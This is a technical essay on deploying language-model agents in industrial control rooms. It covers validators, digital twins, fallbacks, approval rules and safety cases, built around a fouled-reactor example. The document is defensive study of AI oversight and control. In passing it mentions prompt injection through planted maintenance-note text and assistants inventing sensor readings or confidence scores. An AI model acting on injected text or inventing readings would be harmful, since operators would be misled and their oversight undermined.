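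A more serious difficulty is working out which states are recoverable. Methods that map them in advance generally don't scale to complex systems, and even the small simulated plant in *OperAItor* has 113 variables. The alternative is to simulate the safe controller's response from the current state, which requires an accurate model of the plant.

### What the fallback should do

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that errors in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite the faults the design allows for. At the reactor, cutting the feed meets the third condition only if the feed valve still moves.

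Doing nothing is a poor fallback for a process that is already heating up. Nowaczyk recommends a "safe halt" when checks fail, in which the agent takes no action, explains why and alerts a person. This works well when the plant is stable and the proposed action was only meant to improve performance. At the fouled reactor, a safe halt would leave the temperature rising by a degree a minute while the operator read the explanation. A small, fixed cut in feed, followed by the alert, would be safer.

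The fallback is also worth building only if it differs from a trip. The interlock already closes the feed valve at 92 °C without an agent. A fallback that cuts the feed to 5 at 87 °C would temporarily halve production but could keep the reactor running.

### Two older models on two simulated plants

*From Detection to Action* tested the loop on two simulated plants with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, two lightweight OpenAI models. The first plant fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth through a main pump or a bypass pump. The second is a stirred-tank reactor much like the one in the running example. The paper ran each model ten times on each fault, with up to five repeat prompts on the reactor.

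| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: weakened main pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing: failed pump, clogged line, leak | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each |
| Mixing: reported total | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
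| Reactor: total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The five mixing faults account for only 50 runs per model. The reported totals would fit if they included ten runs without a fault.

GPT-4o-mini's mistakes on the mixing plant were mostly unnecessary actions. When the main pump was weak, the model issued every command the recovery needed, but it also kept switching on the main pump, which the recovery was supposed to avoid. Of the 184 pump and valve activations in these runs, 71 were unneeded. When a sensor was faulty, the model often chose the bypass although the main route still worked. A symbolic rule that allows only the equipment on the chosen route would prevent the first error but not the second, because the second was in the choice of route.

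The stuck cooling valve case shows how much the loop depends on the model's ability to use the validator's reasons for rejecting a proposal. GPT-4.1-mini found safe setpoints every time, usually after about two further prompts. GPT-4o-mini failed in six runs, mostly because it ran out of attempts, and it never recovered after the validator rejected its first proposal.

Those six failures are less alarming than they look. The study was testing the models, not the fallback, so it counted any run that ended in the fallback as a failure, even if the plant kept operating. In a working plant, a rejected proposal followed by a successful fallback would mean the system had worked as intended.

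Both models did fairly well on fouling, where the recovery was to reduce the feed. The difference between eight and nine successes is too small to mean anything.

The test was easier than a real fault in two ways. The agents received the diagnosis from the monitoring software, so they never had to distinguish fouling from warm cooling water. The simulated reactor also served as its own digital twin, which made the twin's predictions unusually accurate. But both models are well behind those available in late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Even a perfect score of 60 out of 60 is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5 percent, by the testing bound given earlier.

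### Comparing ways to validate

*OperAItor*, from the same research group in November 2026, compares validators directly. Four small language models each faced 20 scenarios with up to three simultaneous faults at a simulated acetone plant, under five arrangements:

- no validation, beyond checking that the plant could execute the command
- a language model as judge
- simulation on a digital twin
- fixed admissibility checks, which ask whether the evidence supports the action, whether the agent has the authority for it and whether the procedures allow it
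- the same checks with a prediction of the consequences

Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. For GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, the arrangements with validation reduced this to between five and eight stops and saved $209,000 to $265,000 of the $399,000 that the faults would have cost at the study's assumed prices.

The validator's effect is clearest with Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of the four models. It had 13 stops without validation, 7 with the fixed checks, and 15 with a language model as judge. These results suggest that a second language model is a poor substitute for fixed checks. They don't prove that the judge did harm, since a difference of two stops in 20 scenarios could easily be chance.

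In *VerAct*, Nguyen found a similar problem when language models verified their own actions. Self-checking reduced performance by 41 percent, mainly because the models confused the timing of events or made arithmetic mistakes. Moving verification into a separate symbolic layer gave an 80.1 percent success rate over 28,080 runs, with no constraint violations. Fixed software that enforces the constraints should prevent all violations, so the success rate is more informative. It shows that an agent can still complete most of its work under strict checks.

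Some faults leave a validator nothing to accept. In four of *OperAItor*'s scenarios, the condenser that cools the distillation column's vapour loses most of its cooling, and a separate analysis found no single action that would save the plant. The reason is much the same as at the fouled reactor. The fault reduces the condenser's effectiveness to a fifth of normal. Its cooling valve is usually about 60 percent open, so opening it fully can increase cooling by a factor of at most 1/0.6. At the same temperatures, the condenser would then remove

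0.2 × (1/0.6) ≈ 0.33

or a third of the usual heat. If no combination of actions works either, the best possible result is four stops, and the most successful arrangements came within one of that. An agent's rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless one knows which faults it could have fixed.

The acetone plant also shows why rules from one plant can be dangerous at another. Its reaction absorbs heat, and so does the incoming feed. When the pressure first gets too high, the interlock stops the heating but keeps the feed running. An agent that had learned to cut the feed of an overheating reactor could make this one hotter. Engineers have to build the rules, the knowledge graph and the twin for each plant, and Vyas and colleagues consider the knowledge graph the largest cost of deploying such a system.

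### Checks against the plant's own diagrams

A plant without a digital twin will usually have piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how its vessels, pipes, valves and sensors connect. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) bases a symbolic validator on these diagrams. The language model only observes the plant and suggests actions. Fixed software then verifies each proposal and carries out the ones that pass.

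The validator treats the diagram as a graph and makes four kinds of check. The examples are from the running case:

- whether the named item exists, which rules out the standby coolant pump
- whether anything can actuate it, since a command to "open" a temperature sensor makes no sense
- whether the proposal is consistent with the item's fail state, the position a valve takes when it loses power or air
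- what lies downstream, such as the distillation column that depends on the reactor's output

The validator also checks each proposal against a list of actions forbidden in that scenario. Schall tested the system on five simulated scenarios, three of them derived from the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant model that researchers have used since 1993. In 50 runs with language models, 10 to 70 percent of runs included unsafe proposals, depending on the scenario. The validator caught every proposal that broke a structural rule or appeared on the forbidden list. It also caught every such error in a set of 43 proposals written to test it.

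The wide range of unsafe proposals is a good reason to have a validator. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only the kinds of error the checks were built to find. A setpoint of 75 °C breaks no rule about pipes and valves, so this validator would stop it only if somebody had put it on the forbidden list. The detection rate also leaves out false rejections, so a validator that rejected every proposal would also get a perfect score.

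### Delays and repeated attempts

Checking takes time, and the reactor gets hotter while the software works. In *From Detection to Action*, runs took about 30 to 55 seconds on average, depending on the fault and the model. The language model took only two to four seconds for each decision. The rest of the time went to retrieving facts, running simulations, logging and repeating rejected steps.

The fouled reactor warms by about 0.8 °C in 50 seconds. If the alarm sounds at 86 °C and the safe controller takes over at 87 °C, the agent has time for roughly one run of that length. The validator should also recheck the accepted action against current readings, because its verdict applies to the plant's state at the start of the run. *OperAItor* provides no evidence about the effects of delay, because its simulated plant was paused while the agents and validators worked.

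Plants can save time by running the quick symbolic checks first and simulating only the proposals that pass. They can also run the language model on site to avoid network delays. Vyas and colleagues judge that online models are fast enough for slow supervisory tasks, where a decision may take tens of seconds. Language models are still too slow to handle faults that need a reaction within milliseconds.

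Repeated attempts have a less obvious cost. Suppose that a fault is difficult and only 10 percent of the agent's proposals are good. The validator accepts every good proposal but also lets through 5 percent of the bad ones. If each attempt is independent, the outcomes are:

| | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The plant receives a good action | 10% | 37% |
| The plant receives a bad action | 4.5% | 17% |
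| The fallback takes over | 85.5% | 46% |

The validator stops 95 percent of bad proposals, but with a hard fault, almost a third of the actions it accepts are still bad. With an easy fault, where 60 percent of proposals are good, only about 3 percent of accepted actions would be bad. An approval is therefore less reliable for hard faults, where operators most need help.

Feedback should improve the agent's later proposals, but it can also steer the agent towards errors the validator doesn't check for. Vyas and colleagues suggest stopping when the agent keeps failing in the same way, rather than after a set number of attempts. This is sensible, because an agent that has proposed more cooling three times has probably misdiagnosed the fault.

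### Faults and errors outside the model

Every validator's verdicts are only as good as its description of the plant. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that a twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled. If a new contaminant made the reaction release more heat, a twin that did not model that effect could approve a feed cut that was much too small. This limits the main argument for using agents, which is that they could help with faults nobody anticipated. An agent may well propose a good response to a new fault, but the validator cannot reliably confirm it.

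The twin can also be wrong about a familiar fault. Suppose the jacket could remove 1.35 times the heat the reaction releases at the normal feed of 10, with a clean wall and the valve fully open. Fouling has reduced the wall's performance to 70 percent, so the jacket can remove only 0.7 × 1.35 = 0.945 times that heat, and the temperature rises. If nobody has updated the twin since the wall was clean, it will show plenty of spare cooling and approve the 75 °C setpoint.

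The plant's data would reveal this error. A twin that models a clean wall would predict a falling temperature at a valve position of 97 percent, but the real temperature has been rising. Software could compare the twin's predictions with the last hour of measurements before relying on its forecast, and send the decision straight to the fallback if they disagree.

Engineers can also require a proposal to work across a range of possible conditions. If the heat released is proportional to the feed, a wall at 70 percent of its clean performance can support a feed of about 9.4, and a wall at 50 percent only about 6.7. A cut to 7 would pass in the first case and fail in the second. A validator that had to allow for both would reject any feed above about 6.7. This caution reduces production and leads to more rejected proposals, including some that would have worked.

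*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to a laboratory machine that moves a thin web of material between rollers. New controller settings from a language model reached the machine only if, in simulation, they respected its limits, improved its performance and stayed within tolerance under the worst assumed modelling errors. Tracking errors fell by 55.7 percent for tension and 82.4 percent for speed, even though the simulation differed considerably from the real machine. The results are encouraging because they come from actual hardware, but they measure how well the agent tuned the machine and don't show how many unsafe settings the test stopped.

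A faulty sensor can cause errors in both the agent and the validator, because both start from the same x_t. The interlocks in *OperAItor* avoid this by using the simulated plant's true state, which is not available in a real plant. The nearest equivalent is the safety instrumented system's own sensor.

Some errors become visible only after the plant has carried out the action. Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the actual process with the prediction when a change is slow to take effect. If the twin predicted that the temperature would peak at 88 °C and it passes 89 °C, the model is wrong, and checking another proposal against the same twin is of little use. The software should switch to the fallback, and an operator has to work out what the model left out.

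## Keeping decisions with the operator

When a digital twin's prediction fails, an operator has to decide what to do without it. Plants can try to keep operators in charge by requiring their approval before an agent's action takes effect. But approval does not keep the decision with operators if they click "accept" only because they have no time to do anything else.

### What makes approval a decision

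*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight: the ability to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests, but suggests that making the work more motivating could help. At the fouled reactor, an operator would need evidence that does not come from the agent, time to use it, another course of action, and a way to stop the agent.

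Agreement between agents is not independent evidence if they all rely on the same source. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that several agents repeating one interpretation of a logbook entry do not corroborate it. If the entry concerns a valve, the valve position on the console is better evidence, unless the position sensor is stuck. A coolant flow meter is better still, because near-maximum flow is hard to reconcile with a valve that is only 60 percent open.

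The operator also has to notice the evidence. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a simulator study of pilots who opened the computer page they needed to detect an error. Nearly 25 percent of them still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Time is the hardest condition to meet at the reactor. The temperature rises 1 °C a minute from 86 °C, and a feed cut must start by 88 °C to prevent a trip. If the agent takes 50 seconds to produce a proposal, the operator has about 70 seconds left. That is enough time to read the valve position and the coolant flow, but probably not enough to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

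A plant can gain time by making the small, fixed feed cut already suggested as a fallback and by alerting the operator sooner. The valve opened gradually over weeks, so an alert at 80 percent open would give the operator days to decide. The earlier alert is probably the cheapest improvement, since it needs only a simple trend alarm.

Some plants are designed so that operators don't have to act quickly. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) cites a reactor design whose passive cooling works for 72 hours without operator action. Requiring an operator's approval is much easier there than at a plant where operators have two minutes to respond.

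An operator who rejects the 75 °C setpoint still has to deal with the temperature, so the console should show a usable alternative, such as the fixed feed cut, beside the agent's proposal. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. These findings describe feelings, not performance, but people who feel their choice makes no difference may well check less carefully.

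The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya shows why operators must be able to stop automation easily. According to Olson, the copilot accidentally engaged a mode that made the autopilot try to climb while the pilots were landing. Pushing against the control stick did not override it. The pilots could have switched the autopilot off, but they did not work out what it was doing. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

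A reactor operator could face a similar struggle if an agent kept restoring a feed setpoint the operator had just lowered. A single control should therefore remove the agent's write access and cancel its pending commands, while the ordinary control loops keep working. Du and colleagues recommend that operators be able to override agents immediately, and that software report a cancellation as complete only after confirming it.

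They also recommend tying each approval to a particular target, change and set of conditions, and rechecking those conditions before execution. If the operator approves a feed cut at 87 °C but the command waits in a queue until the temperature reaches 90 °C, the approval should have expired.

### Consent, veto and acting first

An agent with write access can wait for approval, act unless someone objects, or act first and report afterwards. These are levels five, six and seven of Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, which Dekker and Woods reproduce in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Choi and Kim call the first two options "consent" and "exception", in line with the NRC's terms. They place the main turning point between a system that only recommends and one that acts with consent, because the operator then becomes an approver instead of a controller.

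Suppose the agent proposes cutting the reactor's feed to 5, and finishes its work at 86.8 °C:

| | Consent | Veto | Act, then report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does at 86.8 °C | Asks for approval | Starts a 60-second countdown | Cuts the feed and notifies the operator |
| If the operator is busy elsewhere | The feed stays at 10 and the interlock trips the reactor at 92 °C | The cut starts at 87.8 °C, just in time | The cut has already started |
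| If the proposal is wrong and nobody responds | The agent changes nothing | The wrong action goes ahead | The wrong action has already started |

Consent and veto give the same result whenever the operator reviews the proposal in time, assuming equally careful review. Let s be the probability of a timely review and a the probability that the agent's proposal is wrong. Moving from consent to veto then adds (1 − s)(1 − a) good actions and (1 − s)a bad ones per proposal. If a good action brings a benefit G and a bad one does harm B, both compared with doing nothing, veto is better when

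B / G < (1 − a) / a

The probability of a timely review, s, cancels out, so it affects how much the choice matters but not which rule is better. If a is 20 percent, the illustrative figure used earlier for abnormal events, veto is better when the harm from a bad action is less than four times the benefit of a good one.

This suggests different rules for different actions. An unnecessary feed cut at this reactor loses some production, so a veto may be enough. Switching off an interlock could cause an accident, so the agent should not be able to do it. Engineers have to decide plant by plant which actions are harmless, because cutting the feed could make the reactor hotter at the simulated acetone plant described earlier.

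The comparison probably favours veto too much, because operators who can agree by doing nothing may look less carefully. But consent can also fail. In one flight-simulator experiment, 30 pilots could reject their automated systems' planned actions. They often missed conflicts between those actions and air traffic control's instructions, especially under time pressure, and most often when the automation did more than they expected.

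An agent that acts first and reports afterwards leaves the operator to decide whether to intervene. Dekker and Woods studied a similar arrangement for air traffic control, in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers went through simulated incidents under the proposed rules. Intervening early was hard to justify and added to the controllers' workload, but intervening late meant taking over a situation that was already getting worse.

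A reactor operator would have the same problem after a feed cut at 87.8 °C. The temperature might rise another 4 °C before the cut takes effect, so an operator who intervenes at 89 °C could undo an action that was about to work, but waiting until 91 °C leaves no time to intervene. Dekker and Woods warn that an alarm threshold for intervention is usually too early or too late. A better display would show the expected temperature curve beside the measured one, so the operator could see within about a minute whether the cut was working as predicted.

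### How NuHF-Claw works

NuHF-Claw makes the need for approval depend on the estimated risk of human error. Xiao and colleagues designed it for nuclear control rooms, where operators now do much of their work through layers of computer screens. It has five steps:

1. Simulator data. The software reads 33 operating parameters from a simulator of a Chinese high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. A neural network uses them to identify the event, which in the trial was a generator's disconnection from an electrical busbar.
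2. Procedure graph. Another program turns the written procedure into a path through the control screens, with the position of every button. One part of the valve check takes 11 consecutive interactions.
3. Cognitive model. A language model writes code for ACT-R, a computer model of human attention, memory and movement. ACT-R simulates an operator following the path and predicts the time required. This part of the system also estimates workload and possible confusion.
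4. Human error probability. The software estimates P_t, the probability of failing because of lack of time, and P_c, the probability of a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. A tool called KRAIL, which uses a language model, estimates P_c from factors such as stress and task complexity.
5. The gate. A Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities by their probabilities, combines these estimates into one risk. If the risk is low, the system may help with minor screen navigation. If it is above a threshold, the system may only suggest actions, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

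The time calculation treats the time required as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Xiao and colleagues use the NRC's recommended spread, σ = 0.28. If the time available, T_a, is fixed, the probability of needing longer is

P_t = 1 − Φ((ln T_a − μ) / σ)

where μ is the logarithm of the median time required and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a task at the fouled reactor takes three minutes on average (the median) and the operator has six, P_t is 0.7 percent. With four minutes available, it is 15 percent. Losing two minutes makes failure more than 20 times as likely.

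The NRC method on which NuHF-Claw draws combines the two probabilities as

P = 1 − (1 − P_t)(1 − P_c)

If P_t is 15 percent and P_c is 5 percent, the total is about 19 percent. NuHF-Claw calculates the total with its Bayesian network, but Xiao and colleagues do not publish the network's probabilities or the gate's threshold.

### What the trial tested

The trial took place on a full-scope simulator with a reactor shutdown procedure. The procedure included an automatic reduction to about half power, six alternating adjustments of feedwater and control rods, a check of 12 valves, and the connection of the shutdown loop. The participants were graduate students in nuclear engineering who had trained on the simulator, not licensed operators. A bonus for speed put them under time pressure.

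Xiao and colleagues report three participants in one place and six in another. Six seems more likely, because three people working 20 to 40 minutes each could not have produced the reported three hours of data.

They report that the predicted times closely matched the students' recorded mouse movements and that questionnaires supported the workload estimates. These were 55.83 out of 100 for the first reactor operator, and 33.33 and 36.67 for two colleagues. A plant could use such estimates to send an approval request to someone who has time to read it.

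These results support the timing and workload models but do not test the gate. Xiao and colleagues report no human error probabilities from the trial and no comparison with the gate switched off. Their statement that NuHF-Claw can "dynamically constrain unsafe autonomous recommendations" therefore describes what the design should do, not a measured effect.

The students also used a paper card, circling each step before doing it and crossing it off afterwards. Xiao and colleagues credit the card with eliminating skipped steps. They did not test the students without it, but a card costs almost nothing and adds no risk of hallucination.

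### Whether the gate protects authority

The gate estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake, not whether the agent's proposal is safe. A calm operator with plenty of time could have a low error probability while the agent recommends 75 °C. The plant would still need a validator for the proposed action.

The gate also requires approval when the operator is least able to give it carefully. A high error probability may mean that the operator is overloaded or short of time, and an approval request adds to the work. It is sensible to keep the agent from acting alone then, but the plant should also bring in a colleague or start an engineered fallback instead of relying on the operator's approval.

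Hallucinations can affect the gate's decisions because language models write the cognitive model's code and help estimate P_c. Suppose P_t is 0.7 percent and the true P_c is 5 percent, for a total of 5.7 percent. If the language model invents a fact about the crew's training and estimates P_c at 0.5 percent, the total falls to 1.2 percent. With a threshold of 3 percent, the gate would then classify a risky situation as safe. The procedure graph limits some errors because the software can check whether a button exists, but it cannot check a judgement about stress or training in the same way.

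The estimate may also arrive too late. KRAIL takes up to 150 seconds, during which the fouled reactor would warm by 2.5 °C. An estimate that began at 86 °C would finish at 88.5 °C, when cutting the feed could no longer prevent a trip. A plant could calculate the risks of known procedures in advance, but then the estimates would not reflect the operator's current state.

A system that judges the operator's state can itself shift authority between the operator and the automation. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) found gaps in the NRC's guidance for automation that changes its role when, for example, an operator seems overloaded. There was too little guidance on which signals should trigger a change, where to set the thresholds, and how long each arrangement should last. If a measurement drifts back and forth across a threshold, control could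 switch every few seconds.

Current estimates of an operator's state are not very precise. Chen and colleagues predicted situation awareness scores with an average error of 13.8 percent, and those scores were operators' own ratings. An operator just above a threshold could easily appear to be below it. Designers can reduce rapid switching by setting separate thresholds for starting and ending a restriction, but this does not make the measurement more accurate.

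NuHF-Claw avoids the most serious form of this problem because its gate restricts the agent and does not take control from the operator. A system that took control from an apparently overloaded operator would be much harder to justify. Higgins and colleagues report limited research suggesting that adaptive automation can help operators understand automation and recover when it fails. The NRC's existing guidance requires enough advance notice of a change for the operator to override it.

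An approval gate can hold the agent's action until the operator responds, but it does not restore awareness that the operator has already lost. If the operator has not followed the cooling valve for weeks, an approval request at 87 °C may be the first sign that anything is wrong.

### Osprey at the Advanced Light Source

The closest published example of a language-model agent changing a working facility's settings after approval comes from the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. Its control-room assistant uses the Osprey framework, which *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes in detail.

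Osprey turns a request into a defined task, selects the relevant tools, and writes a complete plan before using any of them. If plan review is on, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. At the Advanced Light Source, every write to the control system requires the operator's approval.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration on the running machine. A user asked the assistant to find the maximum and minimum gaps of certain magnets over the past three days, then move each gap from its maximum to its minimum and back while measuring the beam size. The assistant found the right channels in a database of about 10,000, retrieved the past values, and wrote and ran the script. As the physicists expected, the beam size at a given gap was the same in both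 directions of movement.

The researchers say that preparation time fell from several hours to a few minutes, a reduction of two orders of magnitude. The measurement itself still took about an hour. If preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would shrink from six hours to just over one, about a sixfold reduction.

The demonstration shows that the assistant can complete a useful task under approval rules, but neither paper reports how often operators rejected its plans or whether they would have caught a planted error, so how well they review plans remains unknown. One approval can also cover many actions. The script measured 30 gap settings in each direction, or about 60 per device. An operator who approves such a script relies on its code, the facility's limits and the ability to interrupt it.

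The conditions were also much easier than those during an alarm at a chemical plant. The operators chose when to run the experiment, and the machine did not become more dangerous while they read the plan. Mistakes would still have been disruptive, since losing the beam usually stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour.

Osprey lets users change the approval settings with short typed commands while it is running. This is convenient in research, but a plant should control those settings as strictly as it controls interlock bypasses. Otherwise a tired operator could remove the approval step during an alarm flood.

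A later deployment at the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois is more cautious. According to Du and colleagues, most of its functions are read-only, and the software checks permitted writes against a list of channels and a limit for each. In one use, the agent runs an existing routine that measures the beam's quality, but does not write the routine's logic. Operators can review a familiar procedure more easily than newly written code. Osprey does not yet settle conflicts between agents controlling the same equipment, which would be a problem at a plant where one agent tried to cut the reactor's feed and another to keep the distillation column supplied.

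### Helping operators to disagree

An operator can form a view before seeing the agent's advice without losing time, because the agent takes about 50 seconds to produce its proposal. During that wait, the console could ask the operator to choose a likely cause and a first action. It could then show the agent's answer beside the operator's choices. This would add some workload, so the form should be optional and take only a few clicks. Physicians did well with this order in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, but the study does not show how much the order helped, because all of them answered first.

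Showing how an automated system reached its advice can also help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but letting them choose how much information to see gave no further improvement. A plant could therefore set one good display for all operators.

At the reactor, an overall confidence score of 80 percent would be less useful than a line that reads "valve position: no current reading". The line identifies the missing fact and takes a second or two to read. It should come from the software that queried the historian, because a language model could invent both the reading and the confidence score.

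Checks against independent sensors require little extra attention from the operator, because software can continuously compare the valve position with the coolant flow and alert the operator only when they disagree. The plant has to buy and calibrate the flow meter, and false alerts would add to the operator's workload. Even so, this is one of the better measures for a fast fault, because it does not depend on the operator remembering to check.

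Planted errors could keep operators used to seeing wrong advice. In the illustrative plant described earlier, each crew reviews about 400 recommendations a year, two of them hazardous. One planted error a month would add only 12 reviews a year and raise the number of hazardous recommendations each crew sees from 2 to 14. But the software would have to withdraw the planted advice before anyone could carry it out, so training on a simulator is safer.

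The evidence for planted errors is mixed. More frequent targets helped in the visual-search research described earlier but also led to more false alarms, and the programmers that Dissanayake and colleagues studied seemed to relax soon after an obvious failure. If operators respond the same way, one planted error a month would not keep them alert, though it could still help the plant measure how often they catch errors.

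Operators preserve some skills by regularly working without the agent, but they also make more wrong decisions. If each crew made one-tenth of its decisions unaided, or about 40 a year, this would add about one wrong decision per crew every three years at the earlier illustrative error rates for routine decisions (1 percent without the agent and 0.15 percent with it). Plants can reduce the risk by choosing quiet shifts for this work and leaving the validator on.

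However, crews need to practise rare faults on a simulator, including some in which the agent is wrong, because routine practice will not teach them to recognise fouling. Four simulator exercises a year would give a crew 20 times as much practice as the one real upset every five years in the earlier example.

### Handing over to manual control

"Manual control" at the reactor normally means the operator chooses the setpoints while the PID loops continue to move the valves. If the operator also takes over a loop, its output should start at the current value, which engineers call a bumpless transfer. Without it, a cooling valve at 97 percent could jump to an old manual setting of 60 percent and make the emergency worse.

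The operator needs to know what the agent has changed and what it has left unfinished. A short display could list the current feed setpoint, the time and size of the last change, and any pending commands. The control system's log should supply this list, because the agent can be wrong about what it has done. The NRC's guidance, as Higgins and colleagues describe it, calls for displays that show the current responsibilities of people and automation, and for confirmation when those responsibilities change.

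The agent may also fail while its program keeps running. Du and colleagues recommend monitoring whether it still receives the observations it needs, as well as whether the program is running. Losing the connection to the historian should trigger a handover before the next fault, while the operator still has time to prepare.

Crews can rehearse the handover by taking over at a bad moment, such as halfway through a recovery based on a wrong diagnosis. The useful measurement is the time from stopping the agent to the first correct action. If crews need t minutes and the temperature rises 1 °C a minute, the handover has to begin by

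88 − t °C

A crew that needs 90 seconds has to take over by 86.5 °C. The agent's first proposal arrives at 86.8 °C, too late for this crew to reject it and still prevent a trip. The plant would have to detect the fouling earlier, automate the fixed feed cut, or accept that the interlock will shut the reactor down.

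## Safety cases, standards and law

A plant that automates the feed cut still has to justify putting an agent in the control room. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For familiar equipment, much of the argument can consist of showing that the design follows a standard. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, says that no generally agreed norms of good safety practice exist for AI, so plants need alternative arguments.

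### A safety case for the reactor adviser

The safety case begins with the agent's purpose and the systems it can access. Suppose the plant wants an adviser for high-temperature alarms at the fouled reactor. The adviser can read the historian and the alarm server, and it can propose setpoints for temperature, level and feed. It cannot write to the control system, so the operator enters every change. Start-ups, shutdowns and interlock settings are outside its permitted use. If the night shift begins asking it about start-ups because it has been helpful with alarms, the safety case no longer covers how the plant is using it.

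Next come the hazards. Engineers often look for them with a hazard and operability study, in which they apply guide words to each thing a system is meant to do. For the advice "cut the feed to 7", four guide words give:

- No: the adviser has lost its data and stays silent, and the operator takes the silence as good news.
- Less: the proposed cut is too small to stop the temperature rising.
- Late: the right advice arrives at 89 °C, when a feed cut can no longer prevent a trip.
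- Other than: the adviser invents a valve position and proposes a temperature setpoint of 75 °C.

Loss of skill does not appear in this list because it can build up while every message is correct. To find it, analysts have to ask what operators will have stopped doing after a year with the adviser, such as watching the valve's trend or working out a cause unaided. They also have to consider deliberate interference. Vyas and colleagues warn that once a language model reads text from the plant, someone could manipulate that text to steer the model, for example by planting an instruction in a maintenance note.

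The analysts then turn the hazards into claims, attach evidence to each, and state what would end the adviser's permission:

| Claim | Evidence | Permission ends if |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser cannot change the plant | Network settings, and test commands that the control system refused | Anyone gives it write access without a new safety case |
| Operators reject dangerous advice in time | Simulator trials with the plant's own crews and planted errors | Crews miss more errors than the case assumes |
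| Crews can handle the fault without the adviser | Timed drills before its introduction and every three months afterwards | A crew becomes clearly slower than it was before |
| The protections face no more demands than their design assumes | Records of every interlock trip and safety-system action | The safety system acts during a fault on which the adviser gave advice |
| The adviser in use is the one the plant tested | Version records for the model, prompt and documents | Any of these changes without a retest |

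A plant has to start the drills before it installs the adviser, because if it first measures its crews' skill a year later, it can't tell whether that skill has declined or was always low.

A single demand on the safety system is a reasonable trigger for suspending the adviser. At the earlier illustrative plant, faults reached the safety system about once in 114 years, so if nothing had changed, the chance of a demand in the adviser's first year would be less than 1 percent. But this trigger is far too slow to use alone. Even if the adviser made demands ten times as frequent, the first would take more than eleven years to occur, on average. The plant should also count interlock trips and the dangerous advice that operators caught.

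The safety case would need more than measurements of the agent alone. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests three measurements that could support functional-safety analysis: how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. An adviser that only writes text takes no actions, so it could score perfectly on all three and still persuade an operator to choose the wrong setpoint.

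The IET guidance is more demanding. It divides an AI assurance case into ten "pillars", including data, security, human factors and maintenance, and the case must also cover how they interact. For example, a stuck temperature sensor is a data problem that becomes a human-factors problem when it misleads both the adviser and the operator.

### An agent with no safety credit

A plant has less to prove if it gives the agent no safety credit, meaning that its risk calculation assumes the agent prevents no accidents. Giving the agent credit can look attractive when the margin is small. The illustrative plant's expected accident rate without an agent was 0.000088 a year, just within its target of 0.0001.

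Suppose managers assume that the adviser will halve the share of control-system failures that operators do not stop, from 10 to 5 percent, and therefore test the safety system every two years instead of every year. Less frequent testing doubles the safety system's probability of failure on demand to 0.02, which cancels the assumed improvement and leaves the total at 0.000088. If the adviser does not help during faults, the true total is 0.000176, well above the target. The fuel-storage guidance described earlier would not permit the 5 percent assumption, because it allows a claim that operators stop at most 90 percent of failures.

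Giving no credit avoids this mistake, but the plant must still show that the adviser rarely makes hazardous recommendations. The plant's remaining margin is only 0.000012 accidents a year. With a safety system that fails once in 100 demands, the adviser can add no more than 0.0012 demands a year. If it makes 2,000 recommendations a year and operators stop 90 percent of the hazardous ones, no more than about one recommendation in 170,000 can be hazardous. By the testing bound given earlier, demonstrating this would take about 500,000 trials without a failure.

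An engineered protection makes the problem much easier. Suppose the plant installs the automatic feed cut at 87 °C with its own sensor and logic, and it stops nine in ten of the faults that reach it. The plant's existing risk falls to 0.0000088 accidents a year, which leaves more room for the adviser's errors:

| | Without the feed cut | With the feed cut |
|---|---|---|
| Extra faults that the adviser may cause each year, after the operator's review | 0.0012 | 0.091 |
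| Hazardous recommendations allowed | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Trials needed without a failure | 500,000 | 6,600 |

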